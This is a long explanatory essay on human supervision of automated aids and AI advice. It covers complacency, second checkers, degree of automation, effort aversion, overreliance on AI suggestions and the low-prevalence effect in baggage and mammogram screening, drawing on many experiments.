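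These times suggest that the second group did not notice the contradiction, because someone who sees that two sources conflict normally stops to think. The researchers tested this with the 88 students by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asking what the readings had shown. Five students had opened all the readings and still followed the aid, and four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth remembered the contradictory readings but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall every reading they had checked.

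Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and attribute it to students withdrawing attention from the readings, which fits the attentional account of complacency. Memory might explain part of it, as a student could read the flow correctly, accept the diagnosis and then misremember the flow as a value that fits it. Asking immediately makes this less likely but does not rule it out, and four people is a small sample. Still, only one of the 11 students who made the error could report the contradictory evidence, so it seems that few deliberately trusted the aid over the readings.

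Most remedies for under-sampling try to get operators to look more often, which would not have helped these students. An employer who audited the click records would have concluded that the students had done their job. Asking operators what they saw, as the Berlin researchers did, is a better test of inspection, but asking after every check would interrupt the work.

### Tired operators and second checkers

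The Berlin group found that students checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly when they were tired. Each of the 32 students worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and spent about three seconds longer checking each diagnosis. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, which half of the students saw by day and the other half at night. Seven of the 16 who saw it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night.

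The seven who missed the error had been opening fewer readings as the session went on, and they opened 61.5% of those needed to check the misdiagnosed fault. The nine who caught it had opened all of them. Some people can therefore check less over time even when the group average remains stable.

The researchers think that the students knew they were tired and made an extra effort to avoid mistakes. This effort had drawbacks, as the students rated the work as more demanding at night and responded more slowly to the communication icon. Those with the most automated aid also had more trouble at night when they had to work without it again. Six faults every 40 minutes kept the students busy. A tired operator on a quiet night shift has neither frequent faults to handle nor an experimenter waiting for the results, so it would be unwise to conclude from this study that tiredness makes supervision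 safer.

Another common precaution is to have two people check the same system. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied this with 36 people and a simulated chemical plant. Each participant had 144 opportunities to cross-check the automation while doing two other tasks. People who believed they were solely responsible made an average of 112 complete checks, while people who had been introduced to a partner with the same job made 85. Over the session, the number of complete checks rose slightly for those working alone and fell slightly for those with a partner.

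Together, the two members of a pair covered 125 of the 144 cases. This was not significantly more than one person covered alone, although the experiment was small enough to miss a modest gain. If both partners had checked as often as someone working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. Cymek and colleagues attribute the shortfall to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share responsibility. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the study measured how much people checked, not how many errors a pair would catch.

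### More automation and harder falls

The students in the 56-person experiment used three versions of the aid. One only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended a response, and the most automated version carried out the whole response once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. These versions differ in what researchers call the *degree of automation*, which is higher when a system does more of the operator's thinking and acting.

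Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. According to this "lumberjack" claim, a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Performance is worse after a failure because operators of highly automated systems look less at the underlying process, understand less of what the automation is doing and lose practice in doing the work themselves. The last reason goes back to Bainbridge.

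The Berlin results support part of the claim. Students using any of the three aids got close to 100% of diagnoses right, compared with an average of 91% for students who worked by hand over the same period. Those with the most automated aid ordered the correct repair after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two. They also did less to verify the hardest diagnoses, usually opening the readings but skipping the adjustments. When the researchers took the aids away at the end, students who had used the less automated versions kept oxygen within limits by hand better than they had at the start, while those who had used the most automated version did slightly worse than they had at the start.

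Students did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often as the degree of automation rose. Six of 14 followed it when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven when it also recommended actions, and five when it carried them out. All three versions gave the same diagnosis, so students may have been about equally tempted to accept it.

Students without an aid got about 9% of faults wrong. Students with one made almost no mistakes when it was right, but 43% of them followed it when it was wrong. As a rough estimate, if an aid is wrong in a share q of cases, its users will get about 0.43q of all faults wrong. This is less than 9% when q is below roughly 21%, so an aid can be wrong quite often and still reduce the total number of mistakes. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it would mislead an employer whose aid tends to fail in critical cases.

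The main evidence for the lumberjack claim is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Wickens, Manzey and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no overall relationship.

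| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Operator's awareness of what the system is doing | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the operator | −0.24 |

The results are all in the claimed direction, but only the one for routine performance is strong. Nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the result for workload just missed statistical significance. The rankings also don't account for effect size, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a large one.

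The researchers found a much sharper pattern in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They therefore advise keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both used the Berlin life-support simulation. The advice may be sound, but the −0.90 should not be taken as a general finding about automation.

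Wickens also describes a more direct test, in which people moved a simulated robotic arm around obstacles. Some steered by hand, some followed a line on the screen that showed the correct path, and some let an autopilot follow the line. After hours of practice and six trials without trouble, the system received wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The proximity warning also failed. The autopilot group had performed best in the routine trials but did worst when the line was wrong. Those who followed the line themselves had done better than those without it in the routine trials, and did little worse than them in the failure.

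### Does the claim hold for experts?

Fifteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who were new to the task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether models built on such data can predict much about complex workplaces. They then tested the lumberjack claim with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that the crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

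In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the failure trials tested a fault in the plant rather than a fault in the automation. The automation in this study helped crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve in the plant did not close. A more capable aid should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so the result does not contradict a claim about what happens when the aid is wrong.

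They also object to how the study measured awareness. The crews had to judge which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the study had no measure of routine performance for comparison. When asked directly, the crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

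These objections make the nuclear study a weaker refutation of the claim, but evidence about experts is still missing. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the claim applies in real workplaces. Employers can still learn from the study about the more common situation, in which the plant fails but the aid does not.

Wickens also reports an experiment in which 48 participants who had worked in air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Its recommendations were right until one sent an aircraft into the path of another. Performance dropped sharply at this first failure, but much less among the half of the participants who had a second display showing the aircraft's altitudes. The ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes a conflict between climbing and descending aircraft hard to see. The second display made the evidence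 against a bad recommendation easier to find, and it slightly improved routine performance. All the participants had the same kind of aid, so the experiment does not show whether a less automated one would have led to a smaller drop.

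## Deciding whether a check is worth the effort

The altitude display probably helped the air traffic controllers because it made recommendations easier to check. Psychologists have long assumed that people avoid work when they can. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", under which a person or animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually learns to choose the one that takes less work. Almost all the evidence came from physical effort. Many writers assumed that the law also applied to thinking, but nobody seems to have tested this directly until 2010, when Kool, McGuire and colleagues let people choose between easier and harder mental tasks (*Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*).

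In their first experiment, 43 people drew 500 cards from two decks on a screen. Each card showed a blue or purple number. People had to say whether a blue number was less than five, or whether a purple number was even. In one deck, the colour stayed the same as on the previous card nine times out of ten, so people mostly repeated the task they had just done. In the other, it changed nine times out of ten, so they had to keep switching. The experimenters did not mention this difference. On average, people chose the easier deck 68% of the time.

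The experimenters had said that the session would last an hour whichever deck people chose, so the easier deck did not seem to offer an earlier finish. Fear of mistakes does not explain the preference either, because the fourteen people who made mistakes more often with the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they had noticed no difference between the decks, yet they chose the easier one 71% of the time, so people can avoid mental effort without knowing it.

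Kool and colleagues found a similar preference in mental arithmetic, where people chose subtractions without carrying 73% of the time. In another experiment, people could win a game by either filling a board with pieces or clearing it. Sometimes the number of pieces suddenly changed, so that someone who had been filling the board found it nearly empty. Clearing it was then quicker but required reversing the rule for which key to press. People pursued the slower goal 43% of the time after such a change, compared with 34% at the start of a game, before they had started on either goal.

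In the card experiment, people gained nothing by choosing the harder deck. But a tedious check may prevent harm, so operators have to weigh the effort against what the check might achieve.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making if the probability that it will help, multiplied by the loss it would avoid, is greater than its cost. If h is the probability, L the loss and c the cost, the condition is

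hL > c.

The best interval for looking at an engine gauge comes from the same kind of comparison.

Suppose the delivery-van software reports a closed bridge. Looking at the bridge camera takes the operator 20 seconds, and a needless detour takes the van 20 minutes. If the operator's time and the van's time are equally valuable, the check is worthwhile when it prevents a needless detour more than once in 60 times. If the operator recognises only half of the false reports, more than one report in 30 must be false for the check to be worthwhile. If a mistake could kill someone, the potential loss is so large that even a very small chance of preventing it justifies the check.

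Operators can therefore check too little because they underestimate h, give too little weight to a loss that falls on someone else, or find the check unpleasant. An employer who sees only that operators skip checks cannot tell these causes apart.

### Learning from a few past checks

Operators are usually not told how often a check will help, so they have to judge it from past cases. Researchers call such choices *decisions from experience*. In these choices, people tend to give rare events too little weight. One explanation is that they act as if they were recalling only a few past cases, when they should be averaging over all of them.

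Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check, and one check in ten saves 15 points. Checking gains 0.1 × 15 − 1 = 0.5 points on average, so the operator should always check. But if the operator recalls five past checks at random, there is a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance that none of them was useful, which makes checking look like a waste. In the other 41% of samples, at least one check saved 15 points, more than the 5 points lost by making all five. An operator who recalled a new sample of five before each decision would therefore check only 41% of the time.

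Rarer events make this worse, even if the stakes rise in proportion. In every row of this table, a check deducts 1 point and gains 0.5 points on average.

| How often a check helps | Points saved when it helps | Samples of 5 past checks with no useful one | Samples of 100 past checks with no useful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15 | 59% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 150 | 95% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 99.5% | 90% |

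If a check finds a critical case only once in 1,000 times, an operator who perfectly remembers 100 checks will still usually have no evidence that it is worthwhile. Better recall helps with moderately rare events, but for very rare ones the operator needs information from outside their own experience.

In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev tested whether people behave like this when checking is easy. In each of three experiments, 48 people made 100 choices between a button marked "Check" and one marked "Continue". The experimenters did not tell them the payoffs, but after each choice showed them what both buttons would have paid. In the table, the first payoff in each cell occurred 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time.

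| Experiment | Payoff without checking | Payoff with checking | Average gain from checking | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 or −11 | +1 or −1 | +0.1 | 41% |
| 2 | always 0 | +1 or −10 | −0.1 | 64% |
| 3 | +1 or +11 | +2 or +1 | −0.1 | 64% |

The first experiment resembles deciding whether to read a short contract that occasionally hides a charge. Each check used 1 point and had a one-in-ten chance of preventing an 11-point loss, so checking gained 0.1 points on average. The share of people who checked fell from 71% in the first round to 54% in the second and 23% in the third. Seeing a check waste a point once or twice was enough to put most people off.

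In the other two experiments, participants checked too much. The second resembles looking at a text message while driving, which usually satisfies the driver's curiosity but occasionally causes a crash. The third resembles continuing to shop around after a good offer, at the risk of losing it. In both, checking gave a better result nine times out of ten but a worse result on average. An operator could make the same mistake by opening the bridge camera for every detour while 19 other vans are on the road. Those vans usually don't need attention in the meantime, so the habit seems harmless until one does.

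In all three experiments, people preferred whichever option paid better most of the time. That was the riskier option in the first two and the safer one in the third, so a taste for risk does not explain the results. Dislike of effort does not explain them either, since checking and not checking took the same number of clicks.

The stakes were tiny, however. A point was worth about half a US cent, so someone who always checked in the first experiment would have earned, on average, about five cents more than someone who never did. People might be more careful with larger sums. The experiments also gave them better feedback than most operators get. An operator who accepts a false closure report may never learn that the bridge was open, but will see each time that a look at the camera was unnecessary. Real supervision could therefore discourage checking even more than the experiments did.

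### Cheaper checks or rewarded checks

In a fourth experiment, Roth and colleagues compared two ways of encouraging people to check. Forty people could take a gamble that won 10 points one time in ten and otherwise lost 1 point, decline it and get nothing, or give up half a point on average to find out whether it would win. Checking was the best policy, averaging 0.5 points a round compared with 0.1 for always gambling. But after any single round, people could see that they would have done better by guessing correctly without checking. They checked only 17.7% of the time.

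Cutting the fee by 80% raised this to 27.3%. Keeping the original fee but adding a reward of 0.4 points for each check raised it to 60%. Each change made checking worth 0.9 points a round on average, but a check with the reward gave the best possible result in three rounds out of four, while a check with the lower fee never did. People seem to have responded more to how often checking beat the alternatives than to how much it gained them on average.

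An employer might instead try to make checking the default, for example with a pre-ticked instruction to look at the bridge camera before accepting a detour. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) tested how well people keep following such recommendations as they gain experience. In their first study, 180 people made 100 choices between a blank button and one labelled as the recommended default. For one group, the recommended button always paid 0.1 points more than the blank one. For the other, it paid 1 point less nine times out of ten and 10 points more the rest of the time, so its average advantage was also 0.1 points.

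People accepted the recommendation 88% of the time when it always paid more, but only 36% of the time when it protected them from a rare loss. The recommended button moved randomly between left and right, so anyone who ignored the label would have chosen it about half the time. The second group was therefore using the label to avoid the better option. They accepted the recommendation slightly more often later in the session, perhaps because some of them were considering more past rounds.

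In a second study, with 165 people, the computer selected the recommended option in advance. People had to act to reject it, and a two-second delay meant that accepting it saved little or no time. In the group for which the recommended option prevented rare losses, acceptance began at about 90%, fell to 38% by the third round and averaged 33%. Preselecting a check may therefore work on an operator's first day but have little effect by the end of the week, although neither study lasted long enough to test that.

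### Checking an AI's route through a maze

In the experiments with buttons, people lost points for checking instead of doing the work of checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) used a task that required thought. In five studies, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

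Earlier experiments had often found that explaining an AI's answer did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought this was because checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem. They argued that an explanation should help more when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check. In their maze experiments, the usual explanation highlighted a path to the suggested exit, and if the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

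Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard, 50-by-50 mazes. A list of written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) did not help at any difficulty. The list contained the same route, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

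The researchers also tried turning the path blue after it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions, but that is too few people to establish that overreliance would stay at zero. The method is also hard to apply elsewhere. It needs software that can mark exactly where a route breaks the rules, and such software could reject the route without asking anyone. For most real tasks, nobody has a program that recognises errors so reliably.

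In the fourth study, 114 participants worked on hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. If one suggestion in five is wrong and a check always finds the right exit, then by the rule for a worthwhile check, checking is worth 10 cents at the higher bonus and a fifth of a cent at the lower. The basic pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so the higher bonus would justify about 30 seconds of checking and the lower one less than a second.

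Half of these participants also saw the highlighted path, which reduced overreliance more than the fiftyfold rise in the bonus did. The estimated effects were 2.47 for the path and 0.93 for the bonus, on the scale of the researchers' statistical models. Two differences between the experiments may explain why the path reduced overreliance when an 80% cut in the fee barely increased checking. People in the fee experiment saw after every round that they could have done better without paying, while the maze participants got no feedback after practice and so did not keep learning that most of their checks had been unnecessary. The highlighted path also made errors easier to find, which raises the probability that a check will help as well as reducing the effort it takes.

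In the last study, 76 people chose between working with an explanation for less pay and working without one for more. They gave up about 17 more credits, out of a possible 100, for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They gave up more pay for the explanations that saved them more work.

In the maze studies, someone who accepted the wrong exit was classed as overreliant whether they had skipped the check or had searched a large maze and got lost. The Berlin researchers could separate these cases because they recorded which readings people opened, but the maze studies counted only final answers. More overreliance in harder mazes could therefore mean that people were less able to check, as well as less willing. The effect of the bonus is stronger evidence that people chose whether to check, because the bonus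 changed neither the mazes nor how often the AI was wrong.

### Less effort when the AI is confident

Unlike the simulated AI in the mazes, many real systems report how confident they are, and an operator can use that confidence to decide which outputs to check. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the internet, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. For each statement, they saw a probability from the AI model GPT-4o that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

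People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. But the statements with confident ratings may also have been easier, and so quicker to judge even without the rating. A second stage, which tested several ways of sharing the work between new participants and the AI, gives a better comparison because each person judged some randomly chosen statements with the AI's rating and others without it. The table shows how the rating changed their effort.

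| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in time per statement | Change in share of statements for which people reported using outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7 percentage points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −3 percentage points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −11 percentage points |

Overall, people spent about 45 seconds per statement with the rating and 48 without it. This reduction was smaller than in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's earlier work on recruiters, in which more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40%, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

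People were sensible to put in less effort when the AI was confident. If the AI is 95% sure and its probabilities are accurate, a check can correct a wrong answer at most 5% of the time, so it is worth no more than 1.75 cents of the 35-cent reward. At 50%, it could be worth up to 17.5 cents. People also got more answers right with the ratings (72.3%) than without them (68.9%). The researchers estimate that working less made people's own information only slightly less accurate, mainly for statements the AI considered probably false.

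People relied on the AI too little. When it rated a statement below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better on average by following its rating. The main reason was that they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. With the mazes, by contrast, the concern was that people accepted bad advice.

The most accurate arrangement left cases to the AI when it was confident and sent only uncertain ones to people, which produced 74.9% correct answers. That suits a task in which all mistakes are equally harmful. But if one output has a 2% chance of an error that would do 100 points of harm, and another has a 50% chance of an error that would do 1 point, checking the first could prevent 2 points of harm on average and checking the second only half a point. An operator who checks the least confident output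 first would therefore choose the wrong one.

An AI's confidence can also be well calibrated on average but misleading for the rare cases an operator most needs to see. An AI may be right about 99% of the outputs to which it gives 99% confidence, yet be wrong half the time about one unusual kind among them. If that kind makes up one case in 2,000, its errors barely change the average. Operators who check less when the AI is confident will then check those cases less too.

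### Declining an explanation

People sometimes avoid information about an automated decision for reasons other than the effort of reading it. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers, using an AI's predictions of who would repay. They had to award a real $10,000 loan to one of two unemployed borrowers, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of the ratings when they had the option.

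Some participants earned a bonus if the loan was repaid. They were more likely than others to ask for the ratings and less likely to ask for the explanations, particularly when they knew that an explanation might involve race or gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, their rate of skipping the explanation was about ten percentage points higher than that of participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones. Effort cannot account for this, because arbitrary details also take effort to read. Chan interprets the behavior as willful ignorance, meaning that people avoided learning that the profitable choice might be discriminatory.

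A second experiment removed the conflict over fairness. Participants considered a loan that the AI had rated high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason for the rating. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would now be a mistake they could recognise. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenter guided them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

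A dispatcher who knows that a bridge has just reopened is best placed to catch an outdated closure report, and so has the most to gain from seeing what the report was based on. But Chan's result suggests that operators with such specialist knowledge may feel they already know enough.

### Effort or expectations?

Beliefs about error rates cannot by themselves explain why people skip checks, because a check with no downside would be worth making however rarely it helped. The downside may be a dislike of thinking, but it can also be the money or time the check takes, or the attention it takes from other work.

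Among these experiments, a dislike of mental effort is clearly needed to explain only the results of Kool and colleagues, who took care to rule out saving time and avoiding mistakes as motives. But their participants were choosing between two tasks, not deciding whether to verify a machine's output. Effort aversion is therefore a plausible cause of skipped checks, though these results do not show that it causes many of them.

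Effort is not needed to explain the results of the button experiments. A small points penalty and judgements based on a few recent cases are enough to produce both too little checking and too much. The study of defaults conflicts with a simple effort account, because people took the trouble to reject an option the computer had already selected.

The effect of the bonus in the mazes can only be explained if checking had some drawback for people, because the bonus changed their pay but not their reasons to expect an error. That drawback may have been time rather than mental effort, as online workers can move on to another paid job when they finish. Checking must have had a drawback for the fact-checkers too, but the main difference between statements was how likely the AI was to be wrong. To isolate the effect of effort, an experimenter would have to vary how hard people had to think while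 keeping the error rate, the reward and the time per check the same.

The same test suggests different explanations for some of the earlier results. Opening a reading took as much effort for the Berlin students trained with missed alarms as for the others, so their expectations probably made them watch more closely. Effort aversion alone cannot easily explain why tired students checked more thoroughly. People who made fewer cross-checks when they had a partner may have done so because a second check is worth much less than a check by someone working alone, rather than because they were loafing. If a partner catches 78% of errors, a second check helps in only the remaining 22%.

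If operators skip checks because they take too much work, an employer can make the evidence easier to read or provide a tool that picks out the situations worth inspecting. If operators skip checks because past ones found nothing, making checks easier may help only a little, as in the experiment where an 80% cut in the fee raised checking from 18% to 27%. Paying for every check worked much better in that experiment, but operators paid to open the evidence may still not take it in. Paying only for errors found would reward careful checking, but errors are rare, so most checks would still earn nothing.

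## Finding rare targets in baggage X-rays and breast screening

Paying for every check can get people to look, but people who look carefully still miss things, and they miss more when targets are rare, even if they can look again. Airport security officers search X-rays of bags for weapons, and radiologists search mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, for signs of cancer. They must judge every image, and each one stays on the screen until they decide. In the older vigilance experiments, the signals soon disappeared, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one.

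In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked untrained people to find tools among overlapping, partly transparent pictures of everyday objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when one in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. A typical searcher will miss about four of 20 bags containing guns and knives in a stack of 40, but eight or nine if the same 20 bags are in a stack of 1,000, according to a talk by Wolfe reported by the Boston radio station WBUR (2011).

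### Answering "nothing there"

As misses rise, false alarms (reports of a target that isn't there) become less common. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had students look for a tool among six objects and told them after each answer whether it was right. The table shows how the 97 students in the analysis performed when unobserved.

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms |
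|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% |

When targets are rare, people seem to demand more evidence before answering "yes". This explains the drop in false alarms better than a loss of concentration, which would probably not reduce them. *Signal detection theory* separates how much evidence people demand from how well they can tell targets from harmless objects. It assumes that every image gives the searcher some amount of evidence for a target, and that images with a target give more on average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the searcher's *sensitivity*. The amount of evidence at which the searcher starts to answer "yes" is the *criterion*. A higher criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses, whereas greater sensitivity can reduce both.

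In Miyazaki's experiment, sensitivity was 3.63 when half of the images contained a tool and 3.45 when 2% did, while the criterion rose steeply. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Rarity shifted the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the least precise studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. The researchers also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

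Whether the shift is a mistake depends on what each error costs. Suppose a share p of images contain a target, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F. To minimise expected loss, the searcher should answer "yes" when the evidence is at least

(1 − p)F / (pM)

times as likely to come from an image with a target as from one without.

If a searcher with a sensitivity of 2 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best criterion is the one that produces the fewest total errors. When half of the images contain a target, the searcher using that criterion misses 16% of the targets and raises false alarms on 16% of the other images. When 2% contain a target, the best criterion reduces false alarms to 0.2% but raises misses to 83%, which would let most weapons through in baggage screening. Keeping the criterion for 50% prevalence would make sense only if a miss were 49 times as bad as a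 false alarm. At the prevalence of breast cancer in screening, about 0.3%, a miss would have to be about 330 times as bad.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was also larger in experiments where people got feedback after every image on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, much as Roth's participants kept seeing that their checks had been wasted. When Song and Wolfe tested people on spotting road hazards, they found the low-prevalence effect only when people received feedback. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the problem for workplaces, where screeners seldom learn straight away whether they were right.

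Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that people have a second threshold, which determines how long they search before answering "no". In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 similar shapes, with a T in one display out of ten. Students who took longer to decide that there was no T tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79, which is very high for a study of this kind. This does not mean that making a hasty searcher wait would produce the same accuracy.

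### Trained screeners and radiologists

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that newly trained airport screeners and specialists who examine cervical cells for cancer also missed more targets when targets were rare, despite their practice and knowledge of the harm a miss can do. Radiologists are harder to test because, at realistic prevalence, they would have to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory to encounter a handful of cancers.

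In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 test mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under invented names, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

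The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Radiologists gave false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in ordinary work and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the laboratory knew that someone would score their answers, which may have made them more careful. Evans and colleagues think motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Miyazaki's experiment gives a rough idea of how much being observed matters. Filming the students reduced misses at the lowest prevalence from 33.4% to 30.7%, far less than the 18-point difference between the clinic and the laboratory.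 Other differences, such as interruptions in a busy clinic, could still have contributed. Wolfe suggests that rarity may cause about half of the misses in breast screening. This estimate is rough because it relies on 50 cancers at one hospital.

People's chance of finding a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, pointed out that any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. A radiologist who is good at finding cancer in general could therefore be poor at spotting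 its unusual forms.

### What eye-tracking adds

A record of answers shows that someone missed a target but not whether they looked at it. Radiology researchers therefore use eye trackers to divide misses into three types. In a search error, the person's eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the person looks at it for longer and still dismisses it. Wolfe notes that researchers have traditionally found the three types about equally common. In many misses, then, the person looked at the target and still missed it, like the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

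Bags are particularly hard to search because their contents are unpredictable and overlap. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) explains that X-ray software usually colours metal blue and organic material, including most explosives, orange. Where the two overlap, the software averages the colours and may show green, the colour of less threatening material. Screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image. In experiments, people looking for two colours at once also looked at many objects of neither colour, which wastes some of that time.

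Practice improves recognition more than it improves searching. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had practised looked at fewer harmless objects and were much better at identifying a weapon once they looked at it. But they were no more likely to look at the weapon, and some of the improvement applied only to the weapons they had practised with.

Experts can also overlook something obvious if it is unlike what they are looking for. Wolfe and colleagues added a picture of a gorilla to chest scans that 24 radiologists were searching for lung nodules. Only four reported the gorilla, which was large and black, unlike the small, round, white nodules. The finding matters because radiologists are also supposed to report other problems they come across, such as a broken rib.

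### Remedies and their cost in false alarms

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. Adding a second searcher did not help much, because the two tended to miss the same targets. If two people each miss 30% of targets independently, both will miss only 9%, but people tend to find the same targets difficult. Cymek's pairs, by contrast, made fewer checks when they shared the work. The evidence on second searchers is mixed, though. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which double reading did reduce the effect.

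Forcing people to search for longer did not reduce misses in difficult searches either. Other researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but they searched no more thoroughly and the effect was just as large. Some misses in easy searches are slips, in which people press the usual "no" button out of habit. Letting people correct their answers prevents these but does little to reduce misses in harder searches.

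Changing the question worked better. When researchers asked people to pick the object that looked most like the target, without asking whether a target was present, the prevalence effect disappeared. But this method makes people pick an object in every bag, even the harmless ones. When another research group then asked people whether the object they had picked was a target, the effect returned. This fits the criterion account, since people could find the most likely object but were reluctant to call it a target.

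Of the seven 2007 remedies, only bursts of frequent targets improved detection of rare ones. Chen and Howe describe the procedure in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). People searched 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. At intervals, they also searched ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target, with feedback after each answer. They then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones, but false alarms rose and sensitivity stayed about the same. In later experiments with airport screeners and cervical-cell specialists, bursts improved sensitivity as well. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so employers would have to repeat the bursts often.

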